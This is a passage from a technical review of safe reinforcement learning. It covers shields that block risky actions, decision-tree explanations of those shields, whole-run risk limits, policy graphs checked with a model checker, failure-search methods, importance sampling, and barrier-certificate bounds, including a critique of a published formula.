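A developer who has a complete model of a task can also use it to build a shield, a filter that checks the network's actions while the agent is running and blocks any that are too likely to lead to a violation of the safety property. The network still selects all other actions.

A shield is usually a large table of the actions allowed in each state, and is hardly easier to read than the network. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025) explains the shield's decisions with a hierarchy of small decision trees.

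### How a shield decides what to block

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes two shield designs. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A post-shield checks the action the agent has chosen and, if it is too risky, replaces it with another, such as braking. Post-shields work with any training algorithm, but they can distort what the agent learns, because the outcome may come from an action the agent did not choose.

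Both designs need a number for the risk of each action. This is the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action now and the safest available actions from then on:

risk(s, a) = Σ p(s′ | s, a) × r(s′)

The sum runs over the possible next states s′, p is the transition function, and r(s′) is the lowest violation probability that any policy can achieve from s′. A model checker computes these values in much the same way as the probabilities in the platelet study.

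Suppose the robot can either drive through a narrow gap or turn back. In the gap, it has a 2% chance of sliding into a pillar, and on the far side even the safest actions carry a risk of 0.01. The risk of driving through is therefore 0.02 × 1 + 0.98 × 0.01, or about 0.03. Turning back leads to open floor, where the safest actions carry a risk of 0.005, so the risk of turning back is also 0.005.

The developer sets a threshold for the risk of an action, which sorts the states into four classes:

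- In a safe state, every action is within the threshold, and the shield allows them all.
- In a critical state, some actions are within the threshold and others exceed it. The shield blocks the ones that exceed it.
- In a dangerous state, no violation has happened yet, but every action exceeds the threshold. The shield of Rieder and colleagues allows only the least risky action.
- In an unsafe state, the agent has already violated the safety property.

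The robot's state is safe if the threshold is 0.05, critical if it is 0.01 and dangerous if it is 0.001. A state labelled "safe" can therefore still carry risk, but only as much as whoever set the threshold considers acceptable.

### Three trees for three questions

A single tree that reproduces a whole shield tends to be large because each leaf must give a set of allowed actions instead of one action. With five actions, there are 31 possible sets. Rieder and colleagues split the explanation into three trees that a user can consult in turn. In their example, a car at position 3 is approaching an obstacle at position 7, and the user wants to know why the shield blocks the car from keeping its speed.

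1. The state tree gives the class of the present state. Here the state is critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away.
2. The action tree shows which actions the shield allows in the states that share a leaf of the state tree. Here it allows only braking, because the obstacle is less than 5 metres away. At a greater distance, the car could also keep its speed.
3. The consequence tree shows what could happen after a blocked action. If the car kept its speed, it would move to position 5, and from there it would hit the obstacle within two steps even if it braked.

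In a dangerous state, the action tree shows which action is least risky. The software builds the state tree in advance and the other two when a user asks for them.

To build a consequence tree, the software assumes that the agent takes the blocked action and then only the safest actions. It collects runs that end in a violation, from most to least probable, until their combined probability passes the threshold. It then merges runs that begin the same way. The tree contains enough violating runs to justify blocking the action, but it does not list everything that could go wrong.

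### A blocked move in Frozen Lake

Frozen Lake is a standard test in which an agent crosses a grid of ice without falling into a hole. The agent can move north, south, east or west, and on each move it has a 0.05 chance of sliding in a different direction. Rieder and colleagues set the threshold at 0.075 and put no limit on the number of steps.

At position (6, 7), the shield blocks a move north. The consequence tree contains runs that end in a hole with a combined probability of 0.08, which exceeds the threshold. The true risk may be higher, because the search stops as soon as the total passes 0.075. A slip on the first move has a probability of only 0.05, so the tree must include runs in which the agent falls in later, even though it moves as safely as it can after the first move.

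This could be a close decision. If the true risk is near 0.08 and each fatal run involves a single slip, a 10% lower slip probability would reduce the risk to about 0.072, and the shield would allow the move. The consequence tree shows why the move is too risky in the model, but not how much the shield's decision depends on the model's slip probability.

According to the action tree for dangerous squares, the agent should go east if the nearest hole in that direction is far enough away, and otherwise head for the nearest safe square.

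The shield also helped the agent learn. In five training runs, shielded agents learned to reach the goal, while unshielded agents stayed near the start because they could not explore the area around the holes.

### Tree sizes and computing times

Rieder and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated highway, where a car has to stay at least 20 metres from other vehicles. The threshold was 0, so the shield allowed no risk. The table gives the number of entries in the shield's table and the number of nodes in each tree.

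| Highway task | Shield's table | One tree for the whole shield | State tree | Action trees (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

The paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes for the largest task, with just under 70 nodes in the state tree and an average of 36 in the action trees.

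Most of the reduction comes from using a tree instead of a table. In the largest task, the table has about 420 times as many entries as the single tree has nodes. Splitting the tree into a state tree and action trees helps a user who asks about one situation, since the state tree and one action tree together have about 100 nodes on average. But the split may not make the whole explanation smaller. A state tree with 57 nodes has 29 leaves, and if half of them needed an action tree of average size, those action trees would have more nodes in total than the single tree. The averages can also hide large trees, as in the two-lane task with variable speed, where one action tree has 81 nodes and the others are small.

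On a laptop, the highway shields took 0.1 to 50 seconds to compute, and the trees took 1.3 to 17.4 seconds. For Frozen Lake, the shield took 0.15 seconds on a 5 × 5 grid and 15.4 seconds on a 50 × 50 grid, and each tree took about two seconds. Lakes with more holes needed larger trees, because critical squares are harder to distinguish from dangerous ones when holes are close together.

In the largest highway task, an action tree took up to 3.6 seconds on average to compute. A car travelling at 25 metres per second would cover 90 metres in that time, so a driver could not use the explanation to react. An investigator could use it afterwards, or a developer could compute the action trees in advance, since there is only one for each leaf of the state tree.

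### The role of hand-written predicates

The trees are this small partly because people wrote some of the predicates in them, which are yes-or-no questions about the state. The software can create simple predicates that compare one variable with a number, such as "is the car's speed above 25?" Users can add others that combine several variables. For Frozen Lake, Rieder and colleagues added predicates about the distance to the nearest hole in each direction. For the highway, they added predicates about the distance the car would have left before breaking the 20-metre rule if it braked or accelerated.

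Such predicates contain part of the explanation. A predicate about the distance left after braking involves a small calculation about the future, and the number of nodes in a tree doesn't measure how hard that calculation is to understand. The wording of a predicate can also mislead. One highway predicate, described as being "next to" another vehicle, is true when that vehicle will be within about 20 metres, ahead or behind, after the next step. A reader who took "next to" literally would misunderstand even an accurate tree.

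In the largest highway task, the state tree grew because the car can sometimes escape by moving into the rightmost lane and braking, or by moving back to the middle lane. Rieder and colleagues say that a predicate for these cases would make the tree much smaller, but writing it requires knowing the task well. They plan to look for ways to generate predicates automatically.

### What the trees leave unexplained

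The state and action trees match the shield exactly because software trains them on the shield's complete table until they make no errors. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, the explanation is fully faithful to the shield. VIPER's trees, by contrast, can differ from the network they copy.

The trees explain which actions the shield allows, but not why the policy picks one of them. In a safe state the shield allows every action, so if the car changes lanes on an empty road, the user learns only that the change was allowed. The trees would also be identical for the robot that reads its lidar and the robot that has memorised the room if both ran behind the same shield. Rieder and colleagues want to concentrate future explanations on the states a trained policy visits most often, which would make them more relevant to a particular agent.

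The trees are also only as accurate as the model. In the largest highway task, the shielded car crashed a few times during training, even though the shield allowed only actions with a computed risk of zero. Rieder and colleagues attribute the crashes to inaccuracies in the model. A tree explaining why the shield allowed the actions that led to these crashes would have described the shield correctly but understated the actual risk.

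Writing the model takes considerable effort, which Pranger and Könighofer name as one of the main reasons few reinforcement learning researchers use shields. Their software generates the model automatically for a family of grid games, but users still have to write one for other tasks. The software also has to store every state separately, which limits it to small models.

No one has yet tested whether the trees help people. Rieder and colleagues measure explainability by the number of nodes, though they are interested in running a user study. They also plan to investigate whether generative AI could put the explanations into words for non-specialists. Those words would need a separate check, because a fluent sentence could misstate an exact tree.

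### Why a limit on each action does not limit the whole run

A shield with a threshold of 0.05 can let an agent fail in far more than 5% of runs. Suppose that a run has 20 steps, and at each one the agent can take a shortcut with a 0.05 chance of an immediate crash and no further risk if it then behaves safely. The shield allows each shortcut because its risk is exactly 0.05. If the agent takes all 20 and the risks are independent, the probability of a crash is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64.

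The problem is that the definition of risk assumes the agent will take the safest actions afterwards. The shield relies on this assumption at every step, but the agent can take another risk at the next step.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) gives an example with three steps. At each of the first two, the agent can take a 0.1 risk or avoid it. The third step carries a 0.1 risk that the agent cannot avoid. Suppose the developer wants to limit the risk of the whole run to 0.2 and uses 0.2 as the threshold for each action. If the agent takes the risk at the first step and avoids it at the second, the total risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The calculation for taking the risk at the second step is the same, so the shield allows both risky actions. But an agent that takes both has a total risk of 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

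A threshold of 0 avoids the problem. If the agent starts in a state where it can avoid all risk and the shield allows only zero-risk actions, the whole run has zero risk. The highway shields therefore limit the risk of a whole run in their model, but the Frozen Lake shield does not.

A low threshold can be useful even when it gives no such guarantee. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents to cross slippery tiles beside lava, with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. The shielded agents slipped into the lava only a few times, while the unshielded agent kept slipping in throughout training.

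### Shields that limit the risk of a whole run

Ideally, a shield would keep every policy within the limit for a whole run and never interfere with a policy that already meets it. Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can always do both when the limit is between 0 and 1.

A shield observes only one run at a time, so it cannot always determine whether a policy stays within its risk limit. Suppose a fair coin toss sends a robot into corridor A or corridor B. Each corridor has a safe route and a route that always ends in a crash, and the probability of a crash over the whole run may be at most 0.5. A policy that takes the crash route in only one corridor has a risk of 0.5, which is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both has a risk of 1. When the robot chooses the crash route in corridor A, the shield has no information about what it would have done in corridor B. Blocking the choice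 may interfere with an acceptable policy, but a shield that allows the crash route in both corridors permits a risk of 1.

Heck and colleagues propose a shield that keeps the safety guarantee but blocks some actions unnecessarily. It starts by allowing only the safest actions. It then checks the choices the agent has made or tried to make, each together with the history that led to it. Before allowing another choice, it computes the risk of the worst policy that would then be permitted, and it allows the choice only if that risk is within the limit. In the example, the shield could allow the crash route in corridor A and would then have to block it in corridor B. The order of the checks matters because allowing a useless choice early can leave too little of the risk limit to allow a useful one later.

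An online version starts with no data and updates the shield after each run. Updating it during a run would break the guarantee. The shield could then allow the crash route in whichever corridor the robot was in, A or B, so every run would end in a crash.

Heck and colleagues compared these shields with one that limits how much risk each action may add. The table shows the results for an agent that manages a device's power and tries to serve as many requests as possible before the battery runs out. Without a shield, the agent had a 0.479 probability of reaching an unsafe state.

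| Limit for the whole run | Risk with the per-action shield | Risk with the online shield | Actions the online shield allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.479 | 0.010 | 79% |
| 0.05 | 0.479 | 0.047 | 84% |
| 0.2 | 0.479 | 0.062 | 87% |

The per-action shield blocked nothing, so it left the risk unchanged. But a shield that allowed no risk still permitted 77% of the agent's actions, so the online shield gained little at the strictest limit. Per-action shields sometimes do better. In the larger of two drone delivery tasks, with a limit of 0.2, the per-action shield kept the risk at 0.139 and allowed 92% of actions, while the online shield allowed 73%. The developer cannot tell from the threshold alone which outcome to expect.

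A developer can compute the whole-run risk of the shielded agent with a model checker, as Gross did for the platelet network. The result applies only to that agent, so the developer has to repeat the calculation after any further training. The guarantee from Heck and colleagues covers every policy used with the shield. Both approaches assume that the developer knows the complete model.

Another solution, used in *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026), is to set a separate threshold for each step so that the thresholds add up to no more than the limit for the whole run. For a limit of 0.05 over 20 steps, each step could have a threshold of 0.0025. If the agent could avoid all risk from its starting point, the total risk then cannot exceed 0.05. Otherwise, the risk it cannot avoid at the start has to be subtracted from the 0.05 before the rest is divided among the steps.

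Goodall and Belardinelli say that splitting the budget equally across steps is typically too conservative, because steps that carry no risk use up as much of it as risky ones. They suggest subtracting only the immediate risk of each action and carrying the remainder forward.

Shields that keep track of past risk are harder to explain because they may allow an action in one run and block it in the same state in another. A tree that uses only the current state cannot represent such a shield. Heck and colleagues also built a version that ignores history, which would suit these trees better. In the power-management task, it allowed about as many actions as a version that used history. In the larger drone task, with a limit of 0.2, it allowed only 16% of actions, while the version that used history allowed 74%. An equal split of the budget keeps the threshold constant, so the trees of Rieder and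 colleagues would still describe that shield exactly, but the shield would block more actions than safety requires.

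## Summarising a policy as a graph and searching it for failures

Shields and exact failure probabilities require a complete model of the task, but a developer often has only a trained agent, recordings of its runs and perhaps a simulator that can produce more. The developer can still turn the recordings into a graph small enough for a person to read and a model checker to analyse. However, the graph's probabilities are only estimates, and the graph, like ARLIN's, leaves out anything that never happened in the recordings.

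### Building the graph

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) introduced one way to build such a graph. The algorithm groups recorded states by the action the agent takes. It then repeatedly splits the groups by whichever feature makes the most difference to the agent's expected return, and stops when no feature matters much within any group. Each group becomes a node. The probability on a link is the share of recorded moves out of one group that ended in the other. If the robot left "open floor" 200 times and arrived "beside a pillar" on 10 of them, the link's probability is 0.05.

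A later method, CAPS (Comprehensible Abstract Policy Summarization), is designed to produce graphs that non-experts can read. A user supplies plain-English descriptions that are either true or false of a given state, such as "near the start". CAPS collects up to 500 steps of the agent's behaviour, which for the robot would be only two and a half full runs. It then groups similar states, chooses a level of detail that balances readability against accuracy, and labels each group with the descriptions that fit.

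### Adding risk estimates

*xSRL* (Shefin, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) extends CAPS to show how dangerous each group of states is. It trains two extra networks, called critics, one to estimate the reward that will follow an action and the other to estimate the total cost of the safety violations that will follow. It adds this local explanation to the global CAPS graph by averaging both estimates over the states in each group. If the agent has a fallback policy for dangerous moments, the graph also shows which of the two policies made most of the decisions in each group.

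The graphs were not very faithful to the policies. In tests of about 2,000 steps, they predicted an ordinary agent's action 63% of the time, but only 32% to 34% of the time for three agents with added safety mechanisms. The normalised error in the risk estimates ranged from 33% to 63%. It was below 33.5% in only one of the five cases tested, although Shefin and colleagues give that figure as the upper limit in their introduction.

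They also ran a user study with 270 participants in nine groups of 30. Each group saw one of three types of explanation for one of the three agents with safety mechanisms. The task was Navigation 2, in which the agent must reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Participants watched the agent succeed, then fail when an attacker replaced some of its actions with harmful ones, then succeed under attack with its safety mechanism switched on. They answered questions about what the agent would do in a high-risk state, why, and whether it would reach the goal safely. They also chose the safer of two agents, one with the mechanism and one without.

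| Explanation | Correct answers, no safety mechanism | Correct answers, with safety mechanism | Chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local only | 48% | 69% | 70% |
| Global only (CAPS) | 60% | 74% | 84% |
| Both (xSRL) | 60% | 77% | 81% |

The graph helped people, but there is little sign that adding risk estimates helped further. The difference between 74% and 77% is about ten answers out of 270, which could easily be chance. The last column is also weak evidence of understanding, because participants had already watched the agent fail without the mechanism and succeed with it.

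### Checking an estimated graph

In *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*, Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) pass the CAPS graph to Storm, the model checker from the platelet study. They label a group unsafe if the risk critic's estimate for it exceeds a threshold. Storm then checks whether the agent has at least a required probability, such as 0.95, of reaching its goal without first entering an unsafe group.

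If the answer is no, Storm returns a path through the graph that a developer can read. One path in Navigation 2 leads from the start, with a risk estimate of −0.5, to a group near the danger zone, with an estimate of 0.99, and then into the zone. These estimates are supposed to represent an expected total cost, not a probability, and neither can be below zero.

Merging states can both hide a real failure and create a false one, so the search is inconclusive whether or not it finds such a path. Le and colleagues accept this when the search finds none, but they treat a path as certain proof that the policy is unsafe.

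Suppose the robot can reach the same pillar from two doorways. It arrives slowly from the north doorway and never crashes, but it arrives fast from the south doorway and crashes one time in ten. The graph puts both kinds of arrival into one group, "beside the pillar".

| Starting doorway | Recorded runs | Crashes | Real risk | Risk according to the graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 950 | 0 | 0 | 0.005 |
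| South | 50 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.005 |

The recordings contain 5 crashes in 1,000 visits to the pillar, so the link from "beside the pillar" to "crash" has a probability of 0.005. The model checker assumes that the next step depends only on the present group, so it ignores which doorway the robot came from. If the limit is 0.01, both routes pass, although the real risk from the south is ten times the limit. If the limit is 0.001, the checker reports a violation for the northern route, where the robot never crashes. The figure of 0.005 is correct only if the robot uses the two doorways in the same proportions as in the recordings.

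Topin and Veloso acknowledge that a link's probability may not be exact for any state in a group. They also say that ignoring earlier states introduces errors, though they found the approximation worked well in their tests.

A third doorway that the robot never used in the recordings would not appear in the graph. Rare events can be missing too. If the robot passed a pillar 100 times without crashing, the graph contains no link from that pillar to a crash, yet the real probability of a crash there could be as high as 3% at 95% confidence. An analyst could replace each probability with a range based on the number of visits, since Storm accepts ranges. This would account for small samples, but it would not reveal that a group mixes safe and dangerous states.

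In Le and colleagues' experiments, the number of violations Storm found depended heavily on how the states were grouped. With CAPS, Storm found 5 to 11 violations in each of three tasks. With k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, it found two in Navigation 2 and none in the other tasks, even though the policies were the same and the graphs had similar numbers of groups. The k-means groups matched the agent's actions less well. In Navigation 2, they preserved its action in 60% of groups, compared with 83% for CAPS.

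### Searching for what the graph missed

When Storm finds no violation, Le and colleagues search for one by running the agent again:

1. The search starts from the recorded states with the highest estimated risk.
2. At each step, five networks trained on the recordings process the current state and action. Strong disagreement between them suggests that the recordings contain few similar situations.
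3. If the networks agree, the search alters the state slightly, towards situations where the agent's predictions of its own reward are inconsistent. It can repeat this up to a set number of times.
4. If the risk critic's estimate then exceeds a threshold, the search records a violation and ends the run. Otherwise the agent takes its next action.

They tested the search on Navigation 2, a maze and a simulation of a patient with diabetes. In the simulation, the agent chooses an insulin dose every ten minutes for 24 hours and tries to keep blood glucose between 65 and 105 mg/dL. Each method was limited to 100 runs. One competing method searched only for states that the recordings covered poorly. The other, DRLFuzz, searched for risky states whether or not the recordings covered them.

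The combined search found 94 violations in the maze and 86 in Navigation 2, more than either competitor. DRLFuzz found the most in the insulin task, with 100. Their average distance from the recorded data was only 5.8, compared with more than 49 for the combined search and 534 when that search could alter a state up to 20 times. Le and colleagues take the larger distances as evidence that their search finds new kinds of failure, but a state can also be far from the data because no patient could be in it.

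The combined search found violations that were about twice as varied as DRLFuzz's in the insulin task, but about half as varied in the other two tasks. DRLFuzz was also the fastest method, taking 2.5 seconds in Navigation 2.

These counts may include cases where the agent does not go on to crash, because the published algorithm records a violation when the critic's estimate is high. To confirm a violation, a developer would have to show that the agent can reach the altered state in an ordinary run and that it then fails.

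### Switching to a fallback policy

Le and colleagues then added a simple shield that hands control to a fallback policy when the critic's risk estimate is too high. They trained the fallback policy to behave as differently as possible from one that seeks out danger. With the shield, the search found 63 violations in the maze, down from 94, and 57 in Navigation 2, down from 86. They did not report this test for the insulin task, because a bad dose causes harm only after a delay, which makes it hard to train an effective shield.

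Once the shield was active, the model checker Storm found no violations in either task, but the search still flagged more than half as many as before. A developer who relied on Storm alone would have concluded that the shield had solved the problem. Le and colleagues therefore recommend searching even when the model checker finds no violations.

However, the same critic labels the groups for Storm, identifies violations in the search and activates the shield. If the critic has learned to rate glass doors as harmless, Storm will treat the group in front of one as safe, the search will not record a violation there, and the shield will not activate. The drop from 94 to 63 is therefore better evidence that the agent avoids what the critic rates as dangerous than that it crashes less often.

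Le and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee that their method will miss an existing violation with probability at most δ. It rests on three assumptions:

- Every unsafe run either appears in the graph or starts in a group that the graph marks as high-risk.
- The critic's error stays within a fixed limit for every state and action.
- The five networks fail to recognise an unfamiliar situation with probability at most δ.

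They do not measure whether any of these holds, and the first conflicts with their own warning that the graph may omit critical transitions. The proof also depends on the search examining every unfamiliar region, which 100 runs cannot ensure. Even if the guarantee held, it would limit the chance of overlooking a failure, not the chance that the agent fails. Zolfagharian (2024), in *Safety and Reliability of DRL Agents Through Testing and Safety Monitoring*, argues instead that no testing method can guarantee finding every violation, and proposes also monitoring agents after deployment.

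### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

The search chooses runs for their danger, so finding 94 violations in 100 runs does not mean that the agent fails 94% of the time. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) introduces STARLA, a search method that allows a direct comparison between chosen and random runs.

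STARLA uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects and recombines the most promising runs. It starts with random runs and favours those with low rewards, uncertain choices or a high predicted chance of failure. It joins the beginning of one run to the end of another at a point where the agent's Q-values are nearly the same, and sometimes alters a state. Finally, it executes the new runs to check that the agent really behaves that way. If the agent departs from the planned actions, STARLA gives it the planned state instead of the real one, on the grounds that real sensors are also imprecise.

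Zolfagharian and colleagues compared STARLA with random testing on cart-pole and Mountain Car. They counted a failure in cart-pole when the cart left its track, and in Mountain Car when the car went over the left-hand edge.

| Task | Runs per method | Failures with STARLA | Failures in random runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 5,441 | 2,367 (44%) | 1,789 (33%) |
| Mountain Car | 2,948 | 466 (16%) | 390 (13%) |

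The cart-pole agent was the same in both columns, so the difference between 44% and 33% comes entirely from how each method chose its runs. Only the random runs can be used to estimate a failure rate, and only for the starting positions the testers drew from. The additional failures STARLA found are still useful for debugging, and the researchers also extract readable rules for when the agent fails. But both agents fail so often that random testing finds plenty of failures, so the results do not show how well STARLA would work on an agent that fails once in 10,000 runs.

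### Reweighting the runs

For an agent that rarely fails, a tester can provoke failures and still estimate their rate by using importance sampling. This method gives each failed run a weight that corrects for how much more often it occurs in the test than in ordinary use:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ p(τ)/q(τ)

Here N is the total number of runs, the sum covers the runs that failed, p(τ) is the probability of run τ in ordinary use, and q(τ) is its probability in the test.

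Suppose the robot passes two pillars and crashes only if its wheels slip at both. Each slip has a probability of 0.01, so the failure rate is 0.0001, and 1,000 ordinary runs would probably contain no crash. A tester who raises the slip probability to 0.5 in the simulator will see about 250 crashes in 1,000 runs. Each crash is then weighted by (0.01/0.5)², or 0.0004. With 250 crashes, the estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.0004 / 1,000 = 0.0001, which is the correct rate.

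*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) applied this idea to a simulated humanoid and a driving simulator. The agents failed too rarely to show where to search for failures, so the researchers first studied related agents that failed more often. This let them estimate failure rates in minutes to hours instead of days.

Reweighting works only if the tester can calculate the ratio p(τ)/q(τ). This is easy in the slip example, because the tester set the slip probability and knows the ordinary one. For a complex task, there may be no way to compute the probability of a whole trajectory, as *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) points out. Neither STARLA nor the search by Le and colleagues provides these probabilities. Both alter states during a run, and nobody knows how often the altered states would occur in ordinary use, so a developer cannot convert the number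 of failures they find into a failure rate.

The test must also have some chance of producing every kind of failure. According to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), falsification methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe one. If the robot also crashes into glass doors but the test never sends it towards one, the estimate will be too low however many runs the tester adds. Adaptive importance sampling uses the results of earlier runs to choose later ones. This helps it concentrate on failures it has already found, but those results may contain no information about crashes into glass doors.

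## Bounding the chance of failure with a variational autoencoder

Prashant and Easwaran use a variational autoencoder to find situations that might be dangerous, train the agent further on starting conditions that lead to them, and bound its chance of failure before and after this training.

### Barrier certificates

The method builds on barrier certificates, a tool from control theory. A barrier certificate is a function B that gives each state a number and meets two conditions:

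- B(s) ≥ 0 for every state s in which a run can start.
- If B(s) ≥ 0, then B(s′) ≥ 0 for every state s′ that can come next under the policy.

Every run therefore starts in the region where B is at least 0 and never leaves it. If that region contains no unsafe state, the agent is safe however long it runs.

Suppose the robot drives straight at a pillar, and B is its distance from the pillar minus 0.5 metres. If each step halves B, the robot moves from 2.5 metres away to 1.5, then to 1, then to 0.75. B never becomes negative, so the robot never hits the pillar. But if the wheels can slip, the robot might slide from 0.6 metres to 0.4, making B negative, so B is no longer a certificate.

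Checking the second condition exactly requires a model of how the room responds to the robot's moves. Some researchers train a neural network to act as the certificate, but Marzari and colleagues point out that somebody then has to verify that network. *PAS* (Singh and Easwaran, 2024) instead uses sampled runs, which require only a simulator that can run the policy and return a cost at each step. The resulting guarantee holds only with high probability. Prashant and Easwaran extend this approach with a generative model.

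### From the first policy to the second set of bounds

The method has six steps:

1. Train a policy from images of the task for 100,000 episodes, using a standard algorithm called PPO. After each episode, train a variational autoencoder to reproduce the images the agent has encountered.
2. Run the trained policy 1,000 times and label each run safe or unsafe.
3. Use these runs to fit a strict and a lenient barrier certificate in the autoencoder's latent space, and compute a bound for each.
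4. Find the recorded states that lie inside the lenient region but outside the strict one, which the researchers call "tentatively unsafe". Sample latent points within a distance of 0.05 of each, and decode them into images.
5. Find recorded runs that passed through such states, and train for another 100,000 episodes from the starting states of those runs.
6. Compute the bounds again for the new policy.

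Both certificates have the form B(z) = w · z + b, where z is the list of numbers the encoder produces for a state, w is a list of weights and b is a constant. The strict region begins as the encoded starting states and grows, while the lenient region begins as almost the whole latent space and shrinks. In the robot example, the strict region might cover the open floor, and the lenient region might add the narrow gaps that the robot usually gets through. The extra training would then concentrate on starting positions from which the robot enters a gap.

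In an alternative to step 5, an expert places the agent directly in the decoded scenes, which requires a highly configurable simulator. The paper says it will report results for both versions, but its table has only one row for the method.

### The scenario theorem

The bounds rest on a theorem by Marco Campi and Simone Garatti about optimisation with random samples, or scenarios. Here each scenario is one run. As in the bound from clean runs, N is the number of independent runs, δ is the probability of a misleading sample, and ε is the limit on the probability that a new run violates the constraint. The theorem adds two quantities:

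- k is the number of runs that violate the constraint and that the developer discards before fitting the certificate.
- m is the number of fitted parameters. A linear certificate on n latent numbers has n weights and a constant, so m = n + 1.

Let r = k + m − 1, and let C(a, b) be the number of ways to choose b items from a. The limit ε holds with confidence 1 − δ if

C(r, k) × Σ C(N, i) × εⁱ × (1 − ε)^(N − i) ≤ δ

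where the sum runs from i = 0 to i = r. The sum is the probability of at most r failures in N runs when the true failure rate is ε. Each parameter after the first therefore costs as much as one more failure. The factor C(r, k) adds a further allowance for discarding runs before fitting.

With no violations and one parameter, r is 0, the factor is 1 and only the first term of the sum remains. The condition becomes (1 − ε)^N ≤ δ, which is the bound from clean runs. For N = 1,000 and δ = 0.001, ε is about 0.007. With three parameters and still no violations, ε rises to about 0.011.

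### Results on Ant and CartPole

Prashant and Easwaran tested the method on CartPole and on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with N = 1,000 and δ = 0.001. They compared it with six other ways to continue training for the same number of episodes. Epsilon-greedy training makes the agent act at random 20% of the time, and perturbed exploration adds noise to the outcomes of its actions. CoDE generates new training environments. Genetic curriculum and curriculum adversarial training make conditions harder for the agent. The table gives the two bounds and the average reward, scaled from 0 to 1.

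| Further training | Ant: bounds | Ant: reward | CartPole: bounds | CartPole: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11, 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.21, 0.48 | 0.80 |
| Prashant and Easwaran's method | 0.09, 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.10, 0.15 | 0.96 |
| Ordinary PPO | 0.20, 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.21, 0.43 | 0.91 |
| Epsilon-greedy | 0.22, 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.19, 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Perturbed exploration | 0.12, 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.12, 0.51 | 0.62 |
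| CoDE | 0.08, 0.29 | 0.93 | 0.15, 0.29 | 0.97 |
| Genetic curriculum | 0.14, 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.06, 0.24 | 0.93 |
| Curriculum adversarial training | 0.09, 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.10, 0.19 | 0.95 |

Ordinary PPO hardly improved the larger bound on CartPole and made it worse on Ant, so longer training does not explain the gain. Choosing the starting states seems to help. Curriculum adversarial training came close on both tasks without an autoencoder or a certificate. Its larger bound was 0.06 higher on Ant and 0.04 higher on CartPole, and it earned slightly more reward on Ant. The table gives averages over several training runs but not how much the runs varied, so differences this small may not be repeatable.

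*Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Prashant and Easwaran, 2026), a three-page conference version of the paper, claims that the approach scales significantly better to complex tasks, but a comparison of two tasks is thin evidence for that.

The researchers judge the methods mainly by the gap between the two bounds. A small gap means the estimate is precise, but the agent may still be unsafe. An agent with bounds of 0.50 and 0.51, for example, would fail about half the time. Even the lowest upper bound for Ant, 0.18, allows 180 failures in 1,000 runs. The main text does not define the unsafe states for either task, so a reader cannot tell what kind of failure the 0.18 refers to.

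### An error in the published formula

To compute the bounds, Prashant and Easwaran use a shortcut that they present as a corollary of the theorem. In the notation above, it is

ε ≥ (r + √(2r × ln(1/δ))) / N

With no violations and one parameter, r is 0 and the formula gives a bound of zero. By that formula, a single clean run would show with 99.9% confidence that the agent never fails. The theorem itself bounds the chance of failure at about 0.007 after 1,000 clean runs.

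The conference version repeats the formula and credits it to two earlier papers, the one by Singh and Easwaran and *Probably Approximate Safety Verification of Hybrid Dynamical Systems* (Xue, Fränzle and colleagues, 2019). Both of those papers print something different:

ε ≥ (k + ln(1/δ) + √(ln²(1/δ) + 2k × ln(1/δ))) / N

The 2026 formula lacks the ln(1/δ) outside the square root and the ln²(1/δ) inside it. Xue and colleagues use the longer formula only when there is one free parameter and at least one violation. For samples with no violations, they use the exact bound, 1 − δ^(1/N). The conference version therefore does not correct the error.

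The missing terms matter most when there are few violations. The reported bounds are high enough that restoring them would add only 0.007 or 0.008 to each.

More seriously, the shortcut also leaves out the factor C(r, k), which is 1 for a single parameter but grows quickly with the size of the latent space. Neither version of the paper gives k or the number of latent dimensions. However, solving the shortcut for r gives about 137 for the reported bound of 0.18 on Ant and 111 for the 0.15 on CartPole. The table shows what the full theorem gives for those values of r.

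| Latent dimensions | Ant, reported as 0.18 | CartPole, reported as 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 32 | 0.30 | 0.26 |

The correction would also raise the bounds from before the extra training. With 32 dimensions, Ant's bound would rise from 0.41 to about 0.57. The corrected bounds would still show an improvement, but the numbers in the paper are not the limits that the theorem supports at 99.9% confidence.

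Calling the smaller number a lower bound is also misleading. The theorem only limits a probability from above, so it gives no reason to think that the true failure rate lies between 0.09 and 0.18. It is also unclear what the larger number represents. According to the paper, one bound uses the number of runs that break the constraint "this run is safe", and the other uses the number that break "this run is unsafe". Every run breaks exactly one of the two, so the counts should add up to 1,000. But ε can never be smaller than k/N, so bounds of 0.09 and 0.18 allow at most 90 and 180 violations, or 270 in total.

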